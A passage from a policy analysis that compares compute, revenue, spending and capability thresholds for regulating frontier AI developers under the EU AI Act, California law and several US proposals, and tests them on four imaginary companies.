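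Their approach also makes it less important to define a "new" model. Alder would report at regular intervals on any major new abilities it had found, and separately before any decision likely to bring a large gain in ability. This would help with the company that retrains its model a little every day and never reports a change, but only in part, because Alder would still judge for itself which abilities were "major".

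A size test also has an advantage over a capability test. If the law designates a model because somebody has found a dangerous ability in it, Alder has a reason not to look for one. Under a size test, Alder has the same duties whatever it finds. A size test also covers a large company however efficiently it trains its models, whereas California's definition of a frontier model misses some of the Claude models because their training was efficient.

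Companies may try to avoid being covered by splitting their research budget between subsidiaries. Ball and Ramakrishnan reply that banking and labour law already have ways to treat related companies as one, and that with so few companies at the frontier, such a trick would be obvious. Deciding which research spending to count may be harder. Their sample definition covers work on models meant to match or surpass typical human reasoning across many fields, and a company that also does research on search engines, advertising and robots could easily dispute which salaries count.

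They also expect a spending threshold to need updating less often than a compute threshold. That is probably right, but spending changes quickly too. A year after they suggested a threshold of $1 billion a year, a bill in Congress had a top tier for companies that spend $10 billion over three years.

### The small company with a dangerous model

A size test misses a small company whose model is dangerous. At the 2024 prices that Heim and Koessler used, the compute for the final training run of DeepSeek's V3 would cost a little over $2 million. A company could spend 400 times that amount and still spend less than $1 billion.

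Ball and Ramakrishnan accept the objection. They write that if dangerous abilities spread to many developers, regulating the largest ones will still be necessary but may not be enough. If only a manageable number of smaller companies had such models, a separate law could cover them. If the models were everywhere, governments might consider controls on who may possess or use them, which would threaten personal liberty and might not work without other countries' cooperation. Ball and Ramakrishnan would put more money into protecting critical infrastructure, but admit they have no very good answer to the rest of the problem.

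American legislators have tried several times to cover small developers. Governor Newsom gave this as one reason for vetoing SB 1047 in 2024, warning that smaller, specialised models might prove as dangerous as the large ones. CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework*, a report from a Washington think tank, describes what lawmakers tried next:

- **California.** A draft of SB 53 told the attorney general to report to the legislature if less well-resourced developers might create catastrophic risk. The attorney general could not have added them to the law without a further act, and the provision disappeared before the governor signed the bill.
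- **New York.** An earlier version of the RAISE Act covered distilled models if the compute for them cost at least $5 million. Lawmakers removed this, and CSIS thinks they may have realised that developers could make small, powerful models in other ways.
- **Michigan.** A pending bill covers a model that cost more than $5 million in compute, but only if its developer spent over $100 million on compute for its models in the past year.

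The Michigan bill seems aimed at DeepSeek, whose R1 reportedly cost about $6 million to train. The bill would still not cover a start-up with a total budget of $20 million. The law that Newsom signed in 2025 applies only to developers of very large models, a weakness he had criticised a year earlier.

### Adding money to a compute threshold

Most American proposals combine the size of the training run with the size of the company. California's definitions, as reproduced by Counsel Stack, separate ordinary frontier developers from "large" ones, which together with their affiliates had more than $500 million in gross revenue the year before. All frontier developers must report on new frontier models and serious incidents, but only the large ones must publish a safety framework and send the state their assessments of internal use.

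In Congress, the Republican Jay Obernolte and the Democrat Lori Trahan negotiated a discussion draft called the Great American AI Act. According to the Office of Rep. Jay Obernolte's *Section-by-Section Summary*, it would require developers above the same $500 million threshold to publish a safety framework and pay a licensed outside organisation to check it. In July 2026 the two introduced the frontier-model part as a separate bill, the FRONTIER Act. The Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) sets out three tiers, all starting at 10^26 operations. Every frontier developer would report on its new models and on serious incidents. Large developers would also need a safety framework and a yearly audit, and very large ones would also need a licensed organisation to assess continuously whether their safeguards are adequate.

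Anthropic (2026) proposed a lower compute threshold in June, in its *Advanced AI Framework*. It would cover a developer that trains models with more than 10^25 FLOP and also earns more than $500 million a year from AI or spends more than $1 billion a year on AI research and development:

compute > 10^25 **and** (AI revenue > $500 million **or** AI research > $1 billion)

Adding a second test can only shorten the list of companies covered if a company must meet both tests, and can only lengthen it if meeting either is enough. For example, a laboratory might train a model with 3 × 10^26 FLOP, spend $3 billion a year of its investors' money and have nothing to sell yet.

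| Rule | Compute | Money | Does it cover the laboratory? |
|---|---|---|---|
| California, heavier duties | 10^26 | Revenue above $500 million | No |
| Great American AI Act draft, heavier duties | Frontier models | Revenue above $500 million | No |
| FRONTIER Act, large tier | 10^26 | Revenue above $50 million and $1 billion in AI spending over three years | No |
| FRONTIER Act, very large tier | 10^26 | Revenue above $5 billion and $10 billion in AI spending over three years | No |
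| Anthropic | 10^25 | AI revenue above $500 million a year or $1 billion in AI research a year | Yes |
| Ball and Ramakrishnan's example | None | $1 billion in AI research a year | Yes |

A revenue condition protects small businesses, but it exempts a rich laboratory until it sells its first product, which may be when outsiders know least about its models. In California and under the FRONTIER Act, the laboratory would have only the lighter duties of an ordinary frontier developer. A spending condition is better because an experimental model can be dangerous before it earns anything.

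The bill, *The FRONTIER Act* (Office of Rep. Lori Trahan, 2026), counts money spent on security and evaluation, so a company that tests its models more thoroughly moves closer to the next tier. The EU avoids this by leaving evaluations out of its compute count. There is no good reason for the effect, though it will usually be small with a threshold of $1 billion.

Tests based on gross revenue and on AI revenue can also give different results. A car maker that earns $50 billion from cars and nothing from AI would be a large frontier developer in California if it trained a big enough model. Anthropic's proposal would cover it only if it also spent more than $1 billion a year on AI research. California's test is easier to check because gross revenue is already in the company's accounts.

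A revenue condition matters more when the compute threshold is lower. In May 2026, CSIS found only three models above 10^26 in Epoch AI's estimates: Grok 3, Grok 4 and GPT-4.5. CSIS expected their developers, xAI and OpenAI, to have billions in revenue, so a $500 million condition excluded neither. Many more developers have models above 10^25, and some of them are small.

Laws and proposals differ on who may revise the thresholds. California's law requires only a yearly reassessment, according to the Center for Data Innovation, another think tank, and any change is up to the legislature. Anthropic wants a government agency to review the criteria at least once a year and suggests that a threshold based on capabilities may make sense later. The FRONTIER Act would let a Commerce Department official raise its compute and money thresholds but not lower them. Raising them keeps small companies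 exempt as training gets cheaper. But if efficient models trained with fewer than 10^26 operations turn out to be dangerous, Congress would have to pass another law to cover them.

### Would 10^25 burden small developers?

David Sacks thinks Anthropic's threshold is far too low. In October 2026, he posted that a bill written by Anthropic would eventually "sweep in most of Silicon Valley" and hurt start-ups, according to 24/7 Wall St.'s *Anthropic's AI Safety Bill Reaches Beyond Big Tech, Sacks Warns* (2026). He added that some of the bill's ideas could be reasonable if they applied only to true frontier companies. On 30 November, he argued that the costs would fall on small developers and that richer companies could absorb them more easily, according to EconoTimes' *David Sacks Warns Proposed 10²⁵-FLOPs AI Threshold Could Raise Costs* (2026). The same article puts leading models at about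 10^27 FLOP, a hundred times the proposed threshold.

The objection would be strong if compute were the only condition. A training run of 10^25 FLOP cost about $7 million in 2024. If the price halves every two years, it now costs about $3 million, which many start-ups can raise.

But the June framework also has the revenue and research-spending conditions. Suppose a start-up called Cedar trains an ordinary model with 2 × 10^25 FLOP, earns $40 million a year from AI and spends $150 million on research. The framework wouldn't cover Cedar until its AI revenue had grown more than twelvefold or its research budget almost sevenfold, and by then it would no longer be a small developer.

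Sacks was attacking the draft bill, not the framework. Politico had published the bill the day before his post. TechSpot's *Anthropic wants AI models blocked only if they threaten over $1 billion* (2026) quotes an Anthropic spokesperson as saying the bill represents the framework's proposals. Sacks's complaint about start-ups mostly fails if the bill includes the two money conditions. If the bill leaves them out, he is right, and Anthropic should put them back.

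Anthropic doesn't define "AI-derived revenue". Suppose that a company sells accounting software for $2 billion a year, adds an AI assistant to every product and trains its own model with 10^25 FLOP. Its AI-derived revenue could be the whole $2 billion or only what customers pay extra for the assistant. As more software includes AI, the broader reading would eventually cover many established companies that are nowhere near the frontier. Sacks could reasonably ask for a definition.

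His comparison with leading models is less convincing. McCandlish says Anthropic trained most of its 2026 models with less than 10^26 FLOP, so some leading models were trained with less than ten times the proposed threshold. A threshold of 10^26 would spare more start-ups but also leave out some of the models the law is meant to cover. Anthropic's proposal would cover those models, including its own, and rely on the money conditions to protect small companies.

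A small developer that sells in Europe has a better reason to complain about the EU's AI Act, because its presumption starts at the same 10^25 FLOP and has no minimum revenue or research budget.

### How a model enters the EU's top tier

The EU relies on officials' judgement rather than the financial conditions that the American laws add. According to the AI Act Service Desk's *Article 51* page, which gives the text as amended in July 2026, a model belongs in the top tier if it has high-impact capabilities, or if the Commission decides that it has equivalent capabilities or an equivalent impact.

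The 10^25 FLOP threshold is only a way of proving the first condition. A model that matches the most advanced ones is in the top tier however little compute it used, and on a literal reading its provider must notify the Commission without being asked. Alder bears the burden of proof if its model is above the threshold, but if the model is below it and Alder doesn't notify the Commission, the Commission has to build the case itself.

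Under Article 52, the two-week notification period starts when a model meets the condition or when the provider learns that it will. Alder can calculate its compute in advance, so it may have to notify the Commission before training ends. It can send its arguments for an exception with the notification. If the Commission finds them too weak, it rejects them and the model stays in the tier. If Alder never notifies the Commission, the Commission can designate the model once it learns of it.

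Under the Act, a scientific panel of independent experts can flag a model below the threshold by sending the AI Office a "qualified alert". The panel must suspect that the model poses a concrete risk at EU level or belongs in the top tier, and it must give reasons. The Commission may then investigate and designate the model, but it doesn't have to, and it can also act without an alert.

The Commission bases such a decision on the criteria in Annex XIII:

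- the number of parameters
- the quality or size of the training data
- the training compute, or signs of it such as cost, time and energy use
- the kinds of input and output, such as text, images or biological sequences
- results on benchmarks and other tests, including how well the model learns new tasks, how independently it works and which tools it can use
- its effect on the EU market through its reach, with the presumption at 10,000 business users
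- the number of registered end-users.

The annex doesn't weight its criteria or set a minimum score, so the Commission can designate a model with few parameters and excellent hacking skills, which no American frontier law allows. The result is also hard to predict. A company with a small model, mediocre test results and 12,000 business customers meets one presumption but can't tell from the text whether that is enough for designation.

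The Act requires the Commission to publish a list of the models in the top tier and keep it up to date. The Service Desk's page explains the Commission's power to designate a model by decision, but names no model designated this way. A published decision would help companies a great deal by showing how much weight each criterion carries.

The procedure also depends on information that the Commission may not have. Since August 2026 the AI Office has been able to demand documents from providers, and the scientific panel can ask it to do so when the panel needs them for its work. But the office and the panel have to know which company to ask, and a developer below the threshold that believes its model is unremarkable has no duty to test it for dangerous abilities. The first evidence of such abilities may therefore come from an outside researcher or a victim.

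### Washington's case-by-case decisions

The US government has restricted models in 2026 without a law specifying which models it may restrict. In April, Anthropic announced Claude Mythos, which could find thousands of software flaws by itself. Kevin Hassett, a senior White House official, then said that the administration was considering an order requiring developers to prove new models safe before release. President Trump signed a weaker order in June. According to CSIS, it lets companies choose whether to give the government early access to their models. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation, a testing body in the Commerce Department, also has voluntary agreements with Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI.

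On 12 June the government used export controls, which normally restrict the sale of sensitive goods abroad, to stop Anthropic from giving foreign nationals access to Fable 5, a model of the same class as Mythos. In practice, Anthropic had to withdraw the model from everyone. Lawfare's *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (2026) reports that the government allowed the model back on 1 July, and that OpenAI at first limited the release of GPT-5.6 at the government's request.

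These decisions had one real advantage. Officials looked at what a particular model could do and acted within weeks, without having to wait for a compute figure or a revenue report. A government that finds a serious and unexpected ability in a model should be able to move quickly.

But no company could have read a rule beforehand and known that its model would be next. *Congress Should Do Something* (Bullock, 2026) calls the June order a de facto licensing regime, built on powers that Congress never designed for AI and imposed without due process for Anthropic. Bullock doesn't say that the order was wrong, since that depends on how serious the underlying flaw was. He objects that it caught the government by surprise. The voluntary framework hasn't solved the problem. The administration has refused to release information about it, so outsiders can't tell which abilities it tests for or what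 result would lead to a restriction.

The EU publishes its criteria and lets a designated company ask for a reassessment, whereas in Washington a company can't find out the criteria at all. But the EU's criteria are so open-ended that they settle few cases in advance.

### Who could order a stop

Two proposals would replace these improvised decisions, and they differ mainly in how much trust they place in the government. Under the FRONTIER Act, the Secretary of Commerce could suspend a frontier model's development, release or internal use after finding in writing that the model poses an imminent catastrophic risk. A provisional order would last 45 days and a final one 90 days, unless the Secretary made a new finding. The developer could demand a quick hearing, at which the Secretary would have to justify the order, and could then go to court.

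Anthropic's draft bill would require the Commerce Department to persuade a federal judge before it could block a model. Hashim (2026), in *Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach*, reports that the judge would decide without deferring to the department or to independent evaluators, and would have to consider the harm that blocking the model would do to the developer, its users and the public. Nathan Calvin of the advocacy group Encode points out that the bill doesn't tell the judge to consider the harm from leaving the model available.

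Anthropic's caution is understandable, since it received the June order without a hearing. But its own framework had listed court approval as only one of several possible safeguards, and the draft combines court approval with limits on what states and other federal agencies can do. A model that can plan attacks on hospitals could do a lot of damage while a lawsuit is pending, especially if its developer is about to publish the weights. The FRONTIER Act's approach is better, because a short order followed soon by a hearing protects the company without making the public wait for a judgment. After the criticism, Anthropic's head of federal affairs promised to revise the bill's limits on state law and suggested that later proposals would address some of the other complaints.

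Both proposals also give private evaluators a role in the decision. An evaluator that finds an imminent catastrophic risk must tell the government within 72 hours. The FRONTIER Act would license these evaluators, while Anthropic's draft would let them certify themselves. Bullock expects developers who choose and pay their own evaluators to look for the cheapest and least troublesome, a problem that licensing would partly remedy.

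The FRONTIER Act's emergency power applies only to models trained with more than 10^26 operations. If Fable 5 is among the Claude models that Anthropic trained with less, the power would not cover the model whose withdrawal showed the need for such a law. The bill makes its procedure the only way for federal officials to restrict a frontier model on these grounds, but they could presumably still use export controls to restrict a model below the threshold.

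The Center for Data Innovation wants Congress to direct the Center for AI Standards and Innovation to write a definition based on dangerous capabilities and update it as models improve. Such a definition would fit the June decision better than a compute figure does. The proposal would also let a small government office that depends on developers for access to their models decide which developers the law covers.

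### Four models and five tests

Four imaginary companies illustrate where the tests give different results. Cedar is the start-up from the discussion of Sacks's objection, and by late 2026 its model is well behind the best. Dogwood is a large company in California. Only its staff use its most capable model, to write software and design other models. Elm runs a popular but unremarkable chatbot. Fir is a start-up that took another company's free 14-billion-parameter model and fine-tuned it on a much stronger model's solutions to hacking problems.

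| Developer and model | Training compute (FLOP) | AI revenue a year | AI research a year | Monthly users in the EU | Takes over a well-defended test network? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dogwood, internal model | 3 × 10^26 | $8 billion | $6 billion | None | Yes |
| Fir, small distilled model | 1.6 × 10^24 | $2 million | $15 million | 3,000 | Yes |
| Elm, chatbot | 6 × 10^24 | $600 million | $200 million | 60 million | No |
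| Cedar, outdated model | 2 × 10^25 | $40 million | $150 million | 200,000 | No |

A model meets the capability test if it succeeds on a simulated network such as Zero Energy. The reach test uses the Digital Services Act's threshold of 45 million monthly users in the EU, but counts people who use any product built on the model.

| Model | EU AI Act | California | Anthropic's proposal | Capability test | Reach test |
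|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dogwood, internal | Disputed | Yes, with the heavier duties | Yes, in its risk reports | Yes, if anyone tests it | No |
| Fir, distilled | Only by decision | No | No | Yes, if anyone tests it | No |
| Elm, chatbot | Only by decision, and disputed | No | No | No | Yes |
| Cedar, outdated | Yes, but Cedar can contest it | No | No | No | No |

**Cedar** is a false alarm that only the EU raises. Its model is so far behind the best that Cedar can probably get it out of the top tier, but only after collecting benchmark results and arguing for the change. If Dogwood had trained the same model, Anthropic's proposal would cover it as well, because Dogwood meets the financial conditions. The extra work would be modest, since a developer needs a new system card (a public report on a model's abilities and tests) only if a model is more capable than the developer's earlier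 models or has weaker safeguards.

**Elm** meets the revenue threshold in Anthropic's proposal but used too little compute, and the proposal requires both, so Elm is exempt. That is appropriate for the risk of an attack on a hospital, which Elm's model can't plan, but not for bias or influence on elections, and changing the revenue threshold wouldn't fix this. The Commission could try to designate the model for its reach and would then have to defend its reading of "systemic risk" in court. Elm's chatbot might also come under the Digital Services Act if the Commission classified it as a search engine or platform.

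**Dogwood** is the case that rules about companies handle best. Ball and Ramakrishnan's spending test covers the company without anyone having to know what its model is or whether Dogwood will ever sell it. California's duties on internal use also apply to Dogwood. Anthropic would require developers to publish a risk report at least every six months and to include internal models that are substantially riskier than the ones on sale. Dogwood would make that comparison itself, and a model its staff started using in January might not appear in a report until July. In the EU, the outcome depends on whether using a model inside the company counts as placing it on the market.

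**Fir** is the hardest case. It is too small to meet any of the money conditions, falls far below every compute threshold, and has hardly any users. The EU could designate its model by decision, but under the Commission's usual rule Fir isn't the provider of a new model, because its fine-tuning used nowhere near a third of the original compute (about 4 billion tokens, against the original developer's 18 trillion). The Commission would first have to make an exception, on the ground that a small modification had greatly changed the risk.

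Only the capability test identifies Fir's model directly, and nobody is required to run it. Once the test exists, running it need not be expensive. GPT-6.2 Astra's 12 attempts on Zero Energy cost roughly $2,000 in computing at the median price. An authority that already had a network like Zero Energy could test a model like Fir's for little more than the cost of staff time. But the authority would have to learn of the model before Fir published the weights, and a start-up with 3,000 users can publish them on the afternoon it finishes training.
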